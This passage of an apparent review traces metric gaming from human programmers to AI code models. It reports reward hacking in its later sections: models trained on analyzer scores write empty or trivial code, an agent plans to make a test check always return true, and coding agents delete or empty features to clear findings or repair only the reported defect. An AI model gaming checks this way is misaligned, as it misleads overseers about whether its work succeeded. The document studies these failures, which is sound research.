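Stories about gaming often describe a particular target, what people did about it, and why. Repositories and surveys lack these details. But the stories are a poor guide to how often gaming happens, because people are less likely to tell stories about targets that worked. Some tellers describe what they did or saw at work, while others repeat what they heard.

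### Lines of code at a telecom company and at Apple

A programmer at a large telecom company worked on a project that was late and over budget, and saw the manager respond with a contest to find the best programmer by lines of code. Quality suffered badly. The manager then changed the measure to lines of code per defect, and quality recovered a little. But people still neglected documentation, junior colleagues and existing faults, and they avoided difficult code because it was more likely to produce defects.

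The second rule scored programmers on lines written per defect, which gave them good reason to avoid difficult code. Someone who writes 5,000 easy lines with five defects scores 1,000, while a colleague who writes the hardest 1,000 lines with four defects scores 250. Padding the code would also have raised scores, but the programmer doesn't mention any. Most of this was the neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom predict, not gaming.

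The best-known story about lines of code concerns Bill Atkinson, who wrote the graphics software for Apple's Lisa computer. Andy Hertzfeld, a colleague at Apple, told it on the website Folklore, and MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) reprints it. In early 1982, managers who wanted to finish the Lisa software within six months made every engineer fill in a form each Friday that included the number of lines they had written that week. Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics code, making some operations almost six times faster and removing about 2,000 lines, so he wrote −2000 on his first form.

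Hertzfeld did not know how the managers reacted, only that they stopped asking Atkinson for the form after a couple more weeks. The other engineers may have gone on filling it in. Atkinson honestly reported a negative number for a clear improvement instead of gaming the metric. Pantiuchina and colleagues similarly found improvements that the metrics they studied had missed. By Hertzfeld's account, Atkinson was by far the most important programmer on the project, and a junior engineer might not have dared to report a negative number.

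Programmers have often shared the story *-2000 Lines of Code*. In one online discussion of it (aycangulez, 2010), a commenter asked whether anyone there had really been judged by lines of code, because it "almost seems like an urban legend". Another said their manager had measured bug fixing by comparing the number of lines before and after each fix. Most fixes shortened the code, so the totals were negative or close to zero, and the manager demanded to know why the team was so unproductive.

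A third commenter defended the metric, saying that they did write fewer lines in unproductive weeks. They suggested counting lines added plus lines removed. If Atkinson had replaced 5,000 lines with 3,000, he would then have scored 8,000 instead of −2,000. But a programmer could also earn points by rewriting code that had nothing wrong with it.

Donner (2022) told a similar story, which is hearsay, on a mailing list about the history of Unix, in *Princeton's "Unix: An Oral History"*. In it, a programmer received the worst possible annual review for producing −480,000 lines of code. Another subscriber thought the story fitted IBM's reputation for counting lines, which he or she remembered hearing about in a television documentary.

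### Defect counts and the rules that followed

Douglas Hoffman, a consultant with more than 25 years in software, saw several companies use defect counts to decide when a product was ready to release. Hoffman (2000), in *The Darker Side of Metrics*, describes how they compared the number of defects found with the number fixed. Developers could improve this ratio by postponing defects to a later release, so managers restricted that, and each new restriction led to another form of relabelling:

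| Managers' new rule | What developers did next |
|---|---|
| Justify every postponed defect in person | Merged 25 reports into one as "duplicates" |
| Managers review every duplicate | Closed defects in bulk as "no fix intended" |
| Managers review every change of category | Left defects unassigned, and so uncounted, until a fix was ready |

The 25 "duplicates" had nothing in common except that they concerned the same part of the program. In some companies, developers could neither postpone fixing a known defect nor release a product that had one, so they closed it as "not a defect". It went back on the list only if somebody remembered it during the next project.

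One manager publicly criticised anyone with more than five defects against their modules. From then on, the project, which had 40 modules, never had more than 200 reported defects (five per module) and seldom had fewer. Developers and testers kept other defects on private "pocket lists".

Testers also lowered the failure rate by splitting tests. If one of ten tests cannot run, the failure rate is 10%. Hoffman describes teams that split ten tests of 1,000 lines each into 200 tests of 50 lines each, so that three broken tests made up only 1.5%. In another case, developers did not intend to fix certain known defects and wanted the failing tests removed from the count, but managers would not let the number of tests fall. As a compromise, the testers changed the tests to expect the wrong results, which meant that fixing one of those defects later would make a test fail.

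Hoffman witnessed these events but changed details to protect the companies and sometimes combined several events into one, so the sequence in the table may never have happened in a single place. He writes that every organisation he had observed using metrics for more than a few years behaved bizarrely as a result. As a consultant on software quality, he probably saw a disproportionate number of troubled companies, although he considers most of the people involved hard-working and well intentioned.

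### Numbers on a team's display

In *Gaming the system*, Mark Needham (2011) describes how his team displayed each person's commit count for the day to encourage small, frequent commits. The number of commits rose, and Needham considers the effect mostly positive. But on a couple of occasions, people made 10 or 15 commits on their own machines and pushed them all at the end of the day. This took them straight to the top of the list, but colleagues could not integrate the changes until then. Anyone who broke the build and then fixed it also got credit for both commits.

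Nobody judged the team by its commits, so this display had about as little official importance as GitHub's streak counter. A second display showed how many story points the team had completed in the current work cycle. Story points are the team's own estimates of the size of each task. This display had more official importance because managers judged the team largely by its points. The team itself had asked to see them.

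From then on, the team met or nearly met its planned total every week, which it had not done reliably before. Needham suspects that people had unconsciously begun to estimate more cautiously. If a team gives 4 points to a task that it would once have given 3, the same work counts for a third more points. People also put off technical tasks near the end of a cycle, and a few times they stayed two or three hours late on the last day to finish. The better score therefore came from some mixture of inflated estimates, postponed technical tasks and overtime, but Needham did not measure how much each contributed.

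Some targets fail because people don't care enough about them to game them. In *Gaming Testing Metrics*, Gibbs (2006) recalls a two-and-a-half-year-old project with more than 1,000 defects. A senior developer suggested that everyone fill in an "Estimated Fix Time" for each new defect, hoping that guilt and professional pride would make them keep to their estimates. Most entered multiples of eight hours, and within a few weeks they stopped entering anything.

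This was empty compliance at most, though Gibbs treats it as a lesson about gaming. Many of the defects were disagreements about what the software should do, so a whole number of days may have been the best estimate anyone could give. Missing the estimate also had no consequences, so the estimate was hardly a target.

### A developer with 4,700 findings

First-hand accounts of gaming SonarQube grades or complexity limits are much rarer than those about coverage. The closest is a post in a SonarSource user forum discussion called *Sonar is destroying my job and it's driving me to despair*. The developer who posted it maintains a Java library for military data types, each of which has two identifying numbers. Names in the code therefore end in something like "_1234_567", which breaks SonarQube's naming rules and produces about 4,700 minor findings.

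Other projects at the company had fewer than 100 findings, and the developer overheard someone in a meeting call the difference a job performance problem. When the developer proposed ignoring the naming rules, managers asked, "You want us to cover up 4,700 hits?" The developer therefore expected to have to rename everything, which would make the code harder to read.

The managers had mistaken a justified exception for gaming, and they would have accepted the damaging change as a repair. A researcher who counted fixed findings would make the same mistake. SonarQube itself might still have given the library an A, since the debt ratio is 2.6% if the library has 30,000 lines and each finding takes five minutes to repair.

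Earlier in the discussion, a SonarSource representative told another frustrated developer that companies can let experienced staff mark findings as false positives or "won't fix", and that managers can review those decisions. The representative added that no change to the product will help if a superior trusts the tool completely and the developers very little. The developer with the 4,700 findings replied that a single number encourages managers to behave that way. Both could be right, since the product let companies give staff this permission, but the managers saw using it as a cover-up.

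The developer witnessed the pressure, but the renaming was only a plan when the post appeared. The post, written in anger on a supplier's forum, also gives only one side of the argument.

### Tests that check nothing

The accounts of teams gaming test coverage include the code they wrote. A consultant at Industrial Logic, a software training firm, reviewed the tests of a team whose senior managers had pushed hard for at least 85% coverage. Half the team had spent ten weeks writing hundreds of tests to reach that target. A typical test created an object, called one of its methods, ignored the result and discarded any error. The consultant had to tell the managers that the tests were worthless.

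These tests discarded errors, so they could not reveal even a crash. A team of eight would have spent 40 person-weeks on them. People who wanted only the number could surely have reached it faster, so some of the developers may not have known how to write a good test. Industrial Logic similarly says that gaming is not always intentional. The consultant read the tests but did not see the team write them.

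A less obvious example comes from The Daily WTF, a website that publishes bad code sent in by its readers:

```
Mockito.verify(exportRequest, VerificationModeFactory.atLeast(0))
    .failedRequest(any(), any(), any());
```

Mockito is a Java library that replaces parts of a program with stand-ins, which record how the rest of the program uses them. Here the stand-in is `exportRequest`, and the line checks how many times the program called its `failedRequest` method. Each `any()` accepts any input, and `atLeast(0)` sets the minimum number of calls to zero, so the check can never fail.

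This line does not raise coverage, because checking a stand-in runs none of the program's real code. Any increase comes from the rest of the test. The final line makes the test look as if it checks the outcome, which might satisfy a hurried reviewer or a rule that every test must contain a check.

Replacing `atLeast(0)` with `never()` would make this check useful, because it would then fail whenever the program reported a failed export. The programmer may have intended that and chosen the wrong setting. The website attributes the check to a coverage target, but that is its own interpretation, and it does not quote the programmer.

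Developers could still game a rule that every check must be able to fail. For example, a developer could test that a shop's discount function gives no discount to a customer who has bought nothing. That test might run every line of a short function, but it would still pass if the function never gave anyone a discount.

### Targets for using AI

Lines of code have returned as a measure of output. The AI company Anthropic told investors that each engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The company does not define a contribution, so it is unclear how the figure treats generated tests or code that replaces older code. Montoro describes no reward for volume, so the figure is a measure rather than a target. But Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the code,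 and padding takes almost no effort when an AI model can write thousands of lines a day.

In October 2026, Amazon warned its engineers against measures such as token counts and lines of code. In a memo covered by *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the senior engineer Terk Terkowitz called them "deeply flawed" and argued that turning them into targets could raise costs and add needless complexity. Amazon had already closed Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, in May, after employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb it. Osmonbekov takes the Kirorank story second-hand from the Financial Times, but Fortune (2026) quotes a senior vice-president's reported plea to staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," which makes the story more credible.

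The memo keeps measures of AI use, which Terkowitz says still correlate well with results that matter. It encourages managers to look at the people near the bottom of their team's range and ask why they use AI so little, and to look at those near the top and ask whether their output has kept up. Somebody is always near the bottom, so an engineer who wants to avoid that conversation has a reason to use AI more. The memo also invites engineers to document where AI does not help, which gives them an honest alternative.

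Engineers at three other companies gave first-hand accounts to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. One, an anonymous Microsoft engineer who was fairly new and worried about job security, admitted inflating token use to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". This engineer asks the AI questions that the documentation answers faster, has it build features that nobody plans to use, and gives it work that would be quicker to do by hand.

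Microsoft's dashboards also track the share of code that AI writes, and the engineer's habit of always using the agent would raise that share too. Where companies rely on self-reports, developers could exaggerate the share more directly. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* uses such reports from more than 400 companies and warns that developers may overstate the share if they think AI use affects how employers judge them. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, does not estimate how many overstate it.

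At Salesforce, a desktop tool showed engineers their AI spending and the minimum the company expected, recently $170 a month across two products. They could also look up any colleague's spending. An engineer there told Gergely that many developers found the average and aimed slightly above it, and that some asked AI for programs unrelated to their jobs just to use up tokens. If everyone aimed 10% above the average each time, an average of $170 would rise to $187 and then to $206.

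A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard of token use. It covered more than 85,000 people, who used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. Engineers told Gergely that those at the top produced throwaway work, which colleagues could see in the records of their prompts. One engineer guessed that Meta wanted the extra use as training data for its own models. Gergely writes that Meta abolished the leaderboard after criticism on social media, but Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee took it down voluntarily.

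Shopify, which Gergely believes had the first such leaderboard, seems to have avoided the worst of this. Its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building, and the company has renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, which has caught runaway agents. These checks would not catch a developer who wasted a modest amount each day. This account comes from the manager in charge.

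### How much of the recorded use was gaming

More first-hand accounts would not settle how common gaming is. Suppose 1,000 teams adopt a coverage target, 20 of them game it, and five people write about what they saw. Readers then hear of five failures and no successes, although 980 teams did not game the target. But accounts may also miss cases, because people who are still gaming a target may keep quiet, as they may in surveys.

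Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China, not a software team. From April 2025 the company required about 5,000 staff to each send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Those who missed the target got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined about 2% of average monthly pay. The researchers could measure gaming because they had the text of every query.

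Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. 31% of all queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. But the target also brought in new users. Fewer than 15% of employees had tried the assistant before the target, and another 40% tried it in the next two months. DORA likewise considers encouraging hesitant developers to experiment the clearest benefit of token leaderboards.

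In July, the company lowered the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. The lower target cut use by 29 queries per employee per month, and about 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

Local managers chose when each branch switched, so the timing was not random, although sales had followed similar trends beforehand. Some repeated queries may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but repeated queries clustered near the monthly deadline and became less common under the lower target. The method misses other gaming. It counted a work question as genuine even if the employee already knew the answer, and it would count the Microsoft engineer's questions about the documentation as genuine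 too.

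## AI models trained or steered by code-quality scores

Developers usually train a code-writing AI model in two stages, first to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing and code, and then on scores for its own answers. The model could learn to game metrics at either stage. In the first, it might copy human programmers' habits, including the use of suppression comments, although nobody is scoring its code yet. In the second, it might find a way to raise its score that is rare in human code.

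Cleaning the training data could reduce the habits a model copies from it, but would do little about shortcuts the model discovers because the score rewards them.

### Copying human code

The best evidence of copying concerns "code smells", signs of poor design that do not stop a program from working, such as a function with 20 parameters. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran SonarQube on a collection of about 450,000 Python functions from GitHub that developers have used to train several models. The ten most common smells appeared about 203,000 times. The researchers gave three models 1,000 descriptions of functions from the collection, and SonarQube found 446 smells in the 3,000 functions they wrote.

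Names that break the usual conventions made up 66% of the smells in the human code and 73% in the models' code. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because programmers who had never seen each other's work might also break the same common rule most often.

Changing the training data gives a stronger test. Xue and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the collection, which removed 91.6% of the smells, and trained two more models on the result. One then produced 79.6% fewer smells and the other 83.1% fewer. The comparison is with the original models, so the extra training itself may explain part of the drop. In a sample of 50 repositories, tests confirmed that the rewritten code still worked in only 91.3% of cases.

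A long parameter list is bad code, but writing one isn't gaming a metric. None of the ten smells is a suppression, and no published study appears to have tested whether models copy suppressions from their training data. Copying seems likely, since a suppression comment is ordinary text in a source file. Hu and colleagues counted 1.1 suppressions per 1,000 lines in Python projects that used Pylint, so a model that copied them at the same rate would write about one every 900 lines. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one of them on data with the suppression comments removed, and counting how many suppressions each writes.

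Models have less opportunity to learn relabelling and scope exclusion, because these are often recorded on a server or in settings files, which a training set of separate functions leaves out. Splitting code and writing tests that check nothing both show up in the code itself, so a model could learn them as easily as it learns bad names.

### How a score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a task, and a program gives each answer a score called the reward. Over many rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

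To reward code quality, researchers only have to turn an analyzer's output into a number. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, take the score from 0 to 10 that Pylint gives a program and divide it by 10. Suppose a model writes four programs for one task, and Pylint scores them 9, 7, 6 and 6. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. A widely used algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

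Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average here is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, which gives advantages of 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the first program more likely and the last two less likely. The model therefore moves toward code like the first program, whether that program scored well because it was carefully written or because it contained almost nothing.

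In Austin's model, the employee cares about the customer. Reinforcement learning on an analyzer's score gives an AI model no similar concern, so any tendency to write useful programs has to come from its earlier training or from another part of the reward.

### Rewards for quality alone

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments in which a model was rewarded only when analysis tools found no fault in its code. The model learned to write empty code or comments, which gave the tools nothing to report. Among human practices, this most resembles removal, except that the model never writes the useful code in the first place.

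The researchers then developed a training method called REAL, which also rewards passing tests, and compared it with training on either reward alone. They used versions of one model with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. In the maintainability experiment, the quality reward came from MyPy, a static analyzer for Python. MyPy checks type annotations, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns. These are the results on 519 programming problems:

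| Parameters | What the training rewarded | Passed all tests | Passed MyPy | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No extra training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 billion | MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion | Both (REAL) | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion | No extra training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 billion | MyPy only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
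| 3 billion | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| 3 billion | Both (REAL) | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | No extra training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7 billion | MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion | Both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the MyPy reward alone, the smallest model solved 23 of the problems, down from 102, while all but one of its programs passed MyPy. The figures do not show how many of the failed programs were empty and how many were short programs that did the wrong thing.

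With the same reward, the largest model's test score fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and the share of its programs that passed both checks rose from 10.8% to 54.1%. A likely reason is that a model that can already write a working program can earn the reward legitimately just by adding correct annotations, while one that seldom writes a working program loses less by abandoning the task.

MyPy checks only a small part of maintainability, and a program with perfect annotations can still be hard to follow. It also skips errors on any line with the comment "type: ignore", so a model could pass by adding that comment instead of fixing the errors. The pass rates don't show whether a model did this or annotated the code properly.

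Rewarding the model only for passing tests made its code less secure instead. On a set of database tasks, Yao and colleagues' analysis tool found no security faults in 88% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs before the extra training. After training on tests alone, that figure was 6%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee likewise abandons the unmeasured task.

Other researchers have seen milder or narrower versions of the collapse. In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained two models, with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, using a quality reward based on Ruff, another Python analyzer. They found that penalizing only the issues Ruff reports may push a model toward shorter programs. The shorter programs had fewer reported issues but did not reliably work better. Length alone would not have revealed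 the problem, because a shorter program isn't necessarily worse.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write secure code, with a reward of 1 if its answer passed every check and 0 otherwise. It reports that models learned that writing no code is always "secure". The final model has 32 billion parameters, so the problem may not be limited to very small models.

The maintainability index has the same weakness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, lists deleted code with a perfect maintainability score among the documented cases of gaming. The formula only subtracts points, for volume, complexity and length, so code that contains less loses fewer points. A one-line function with two different symbols has a Halstead volume of 2 and a complexity of 1. It loses 3.6 points for volume, 0.2 for complexity and none for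 length, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Rescaled to 0 to 100, its score is 97.8, compared with 38.6 for the 60-line function in the earlier splitting example.

For an empty file, the formula would need the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so a tool has to handle that case separately. A score of 100 is a natural choice because the score rises as volume shrinks. The formula doesn't measure whether the code works, so *PreMaQ* (2026), which tries to predict the quality of AI-written code, has good reason to report the share of tests passed alongside the index.

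### Rewards that also require working code

The usual remedy is to reward working code as well. In REAL, the reward is a weighted average:

Reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Code that does not run scores −1. As the table shows, this scoring reversed the smallest model's collapse and gave the best combined result at every size.

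Scoring programs by a weighted average of test results and code quality reduces the incentive to write useless code but does not remove it. If the two count equally, a clean program that fails every test still earns 0.5, the same as a working program with one code-quality finding. A model that cannot solve a problem can still gain by submitting clean code.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) puts even more weight on quality. Its reward is 50% code quality, 30% tests and 20% correct formatting. The quality part is 1 / (1 + W), where W is the sum of all findings, weighted by severity. The formula doesn't divide W by the length of the code, so extra code can lower the quality score but never raise it. A correctly formatted answer with no findings would score 0.7 even if it failed every test, which is more than the 0.631 that the paper's smallest model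 averaged after training.

None of Robeyns and Aitchison's three models collapsed, however. All three had higher quality scores when trained with the quality reward than without it. The share of tests passed also rose from 57% to 69% for the first model and stayed at about 60% for the second. It fell from 31% to 22% for the smallest, which had 1 billion parameters, so their conclusion that correctness did not suffer is true of only two of the models.

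To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed people pairs of programs, one from the first model trained with the quality reward and one from the same model without it, and asked which was of higher quality. The raters, who did not know which was which, preferred the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In the published example, that program has type annotations and lacks an unused import. These comparisons are the best evidence in these studies that a quality reward can produce code that people prefer. But the raters looked at the programs without having to change them, and they saw none from the model whose test results fell.

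A stricter design gives no credit for quality until the code works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends tests as the main reward for code generation and other preferences only as a supplement, if possible after the code has passed. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses an analyzer's security findings to lower the reward of code that passes its tests. A weak model, however, may almost never pass, so nearly every answer earns zero and the model has little to learn from.

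Liu and colleagues changed their rule so that an answer earns the full reward only if it contains code and the code is secure. An answer that refuses to write code earns 0.8, because a model should refuse some malicious requests. On these tasks, a model whose code is secure 70% of the time would still earn more on average by refusing. To counter this, the researchers also train the model on ordinary programming tasks and on basic security questions for which refusal earns nothing.

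Another option is to penalise trivial code directly. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a "code complexity" reward for this purpose, worth as much as passing every test. Such a reward could encourage padding if a model can earn it by making a simple program needlessly long or complicated.

Ouyang and colleagues used no tests in their Pylint reward and still got good results. They calculated the reward only for answers containing parseable code, so an empty answer earned nothing. They trained two diffusion models, which refine a whole program step by step instead of writing it from left to right, and counted a problem as solved only if all three attempts passed the tests. One model solved 67.1% of a standard set of short problems after training on Pylint scores, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. On a harder set, the figures were 15.5% and 14.9%.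 The other model gained less and did very slightly worse on one set.

A trivial program would parse too, so this condition doesn't fully explain why the models kept solving problems. Pylint's default formula may have helped. It divides the number of findings by the number of statements, so a one-line program with a single finding, such as missing documentation, can score zero. Rewarding programs only for parsing did much worse, at 7.3% on the harder set. The published results cover working code and length rather than maintainability, so the models may still have learned to raise their Pylint scores in ways a human reader would not value.

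A model can also game the tests. Kadam's review cites a training run at a leading AI company in which an agent planned to make a checking function always return "true". A program can also pass by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers, which earns the reward for working code but produces code nobody could maintain.

### Steering a model without retraining it

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, run an analyzer on its code and ask the model to fix the problems the analyzer reports. Kadam, of the US company Cerby, tested such an "analyzer loop" and nine other techniques on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4.

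In the loop, Pylint and two security tools check the model's first attempt. The model receives up to three findings at a time, with security findings first, and revises its code. The software keeps a revision only if it passes the task's example tests and has fewer findings. Each task allows four calls to the model, enough for a first attempt and three revisions.

The loop uses four calls instead of one, so Kadam also tried using four calls for separate attempts. Software discarded the attempts that failed the example tests and chose, from the rest, the one with the lowest weighted count of findings. The table compares this "best of four" with a single attempt and with the loop. Lower numbers are better for findings and complexity, and higher numbers are better for the judge's rating.

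| Model | Method | Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | AI judge's rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Single attempt | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Best of four | 15.3 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Analyzer loop | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Single attempt | 29.2 | 10.7 | 3.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Best of four | 21.8 | 10.4 | 3.92 |
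| gpt-oss-120b | Analyzer loop | 11.3 | 9.8 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Single attempt | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Analyzer loop | 10.8 | 9.4 | 3.84 |

The loop left 61% to 63% fewer findings than a single attempt on every model. Cognitive complexity fell by only 3% to 9% on three models and rose slightly on the fourth. The AI judge rated the loop's code below the best of four attempts on all four models, but above a single attempt on three of them. A developer who can make four calls therefore seems to get more readable code by choosing among fresh attempts than by using the loop, but with about twice as many findings.

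The models fixed the findings they were given, which was the purpose of the loop, so this is not direct evidence of gaming. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, because Kadam counted findings with SonarQube, which also included reports from the same three tools that guided the revisions.

In Kadam's own ratings of 440 programs, those with fewer analyzer findings usually got better ratings (a correlation of −0.81), which makes the analyzer's count a tempting target. But when the loop pushed the count down directly, the judge's rating rose by only about 0.2 points on three models and fell on the fourth, the kind of weakening that Goodhart's law predicts.

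The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was one of the four models under test and might have favoured its own code. A second judge, from OpenAI, also found no technique better than the best of four on more than one model. But the human ratings put every technique within 0.19 points of the best of four, and none of the differences exceeded the margin of error. Only 110 programs per model were rated, spread across all the techniques, which is too few to detect a modest difference.

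The loop's effect on whether the code works is also uncertain. On an older set of problems, it reduced the solve rate by up to 9.9 percentage points, despite the example tests. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, it made no clear difference. Kadam attributes much of the loss to the older set itself, because the models had probably seen its problems in training and could already solve nearly all of them.

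Security shows a similar gap between the analyzer's findings and the test results. On one set of tasks, the loop cut the share of programs with at least one security finding by about two-thirds. On another set, which tests whether each program both works and is secure, the loop raised the pass rate by 5 to 8 percentage points over a single attempt. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a manager who saw only the findings would probably overestimate the improvement.

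When the models had only one call, instructing them to write maintainable code worsened the results for all four, adding 4.0 to 7.1 findings per 1,000 lines.

Kadam also trained the two Gemma models by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no findings. The trained models then wrote four attempts per task, as in the best-of-four setup. Findings fell to 12.9 and 14.0 per 1,000 lines, and the judge rated the code at least as highly as the untrained models' code. On the new contests, the trained models solved about one percentage point fewer problems, which was within the margin of error. A reward that also required passing tests lowered findings without the collapse that Yao and colleagues saw.

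Stronger models also have less to gain from gaming, because they already tend to write cleaner code. In a single attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code with fewer findings per 1,000 lines and simpler functions than the other three models did. Kadam found that maintainability rose with capability across a wider group of thirteen models. However, on a set of 470 Python tasks, 87% of Opus's programs had at least one maintainability finding, compared with 82% to 86% for the other three.

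A strong model that writes clean code by default might still behave differently if it were rewarded only for its quality score. Yao and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Kadam left out a reward for quality alone because of their result, so the re-evaluation does not test whether a leading model would find the same shortcut.

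## AI coding agents told to clear quality findings

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a repository, editing files and running commands, often for many steps without human help. Developers can give one an analyzer's findings and tell it to clear them. The agent can do this in most of the ways a human programmer can, including suppression and removal, even though the task does not retrain the model and so gives it no reward for a clean report.

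### Repairing a defect or deleting the feature

For *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, each adding a small feature. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. A few defects were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Most broke a project-specific rule, for example by adding a command without the required test.

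Three Anthropic models worked on the pull requests: Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (the largest). Some agents worked without a checker and were instructed to review the change and fix any problems. Others had to fix findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. Wynter ran CodeAssure with and without its deletion check, which alerts the agent when it has deleted a file that the pull request added.

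Each model attempted every pull request five times in each setting, which gives 125 runs on defective code. Wynter counted a run as a removal if the defect was gone but the agent had deleted or emptied a file containing new code, or had undone a renaming that was the purpose of the change.

| Model | Removals working alone | Removals with findings, deletion check off | Removals with findings, deletion check on |
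|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Checking only whether the defects were gone would badly overstate how well the largest model, Fable, repaired code. Working alone, Fable removed the defects in 80% of runs but repaired the code in only 45%. Sonnet removed them in 72% and repaired the code in 47%.

Fable's 44 removals are poor evidence of gaming, because agents working alone had no score to meet. Fable also deleted the new feature in 5 of 25 runs on the correct pull requests, where it had no defect to hide. The removals look more like overzealous reviewing. A human reviewer who thinks a new file breaks the project's rules can send it back, but these agents were told to fix the problem themselves.

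The agents given findings had something like a target, a list to clear. With the deletion check off, they removed features in 65 of 375 runs, compared with 88 for agents working alone. Agents with a list did not remove features more often overall, although Haiku did. But the two groups had different instructions, and the findings explained what a proper repair should achieve, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a target.

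Comparing the runs with the deletion check on and off is more informative, because the instructions, models and pull requests were the same. With the check off, the agents deleted code in about one run in six. Turning it on cut removals from 65 to 9, while the share of runs in which the defects disappeared hardly changed. The agents could therefore usually repair code that they would otherwise have deleted.

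Whether removing a feature counts as gaming depends on why the agents did it. The deletion check makes removal less likely to succeed, but the agent also learns from the check's message that somebody wants to keep the feature. An agent that had misunderstood its task would therefore respond to the message just as one that did not care would. Sonnet often seems to have deleted the file first and restored it after getting the message. With the check on, 27 more of its runs needed a second session, and it made 27 fewer removals.

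The agents could not compile code or run tests, so they had no way to confirm that a rewrite worked. This may have made deletion more common than in a normal working environment. With the deletion check on, Fable made 125 repairs, nine of which failed to compile when Wynter later built the repaired programs.

The deletion check also missed removals within a file. In 21 Python runs initially counted as repairs, the agent kept the new file but deleted the validation code that the pull request was meant to add. The check was on in eight of these runs, nearly as many as the nine removals in the table. An agent can avoid a rule against deleting files by deleting their contents, whether or not it intends to avoid the rule.

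Haiku also showed something like surrogation. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken, but CodeAssure reported only one. In four of its five runs with the deletion check on, Haiku repaired only that call. Working alone, it fixed all four every time.

Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and that company benefits if agents often delete features and its product prevents this. Wynter wrote the defects and scoring rules before any runs and published every outcome, but nobody outside the team checked the edits blind to the setting. The experiment covers only one family of models, and a few pull requests account for much of Fable's result.

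Most of the defects would not have affected the metrics on an ordinary dashboard. Nine free tools, including SonarQube and Pylint, together found only 8 of the 31. An agent told to lower a complexity score might split code rather than remove it, but Wynter's experiment cannot show how often this would happen.

### Revisions that pass the analyzer but not a reviewer

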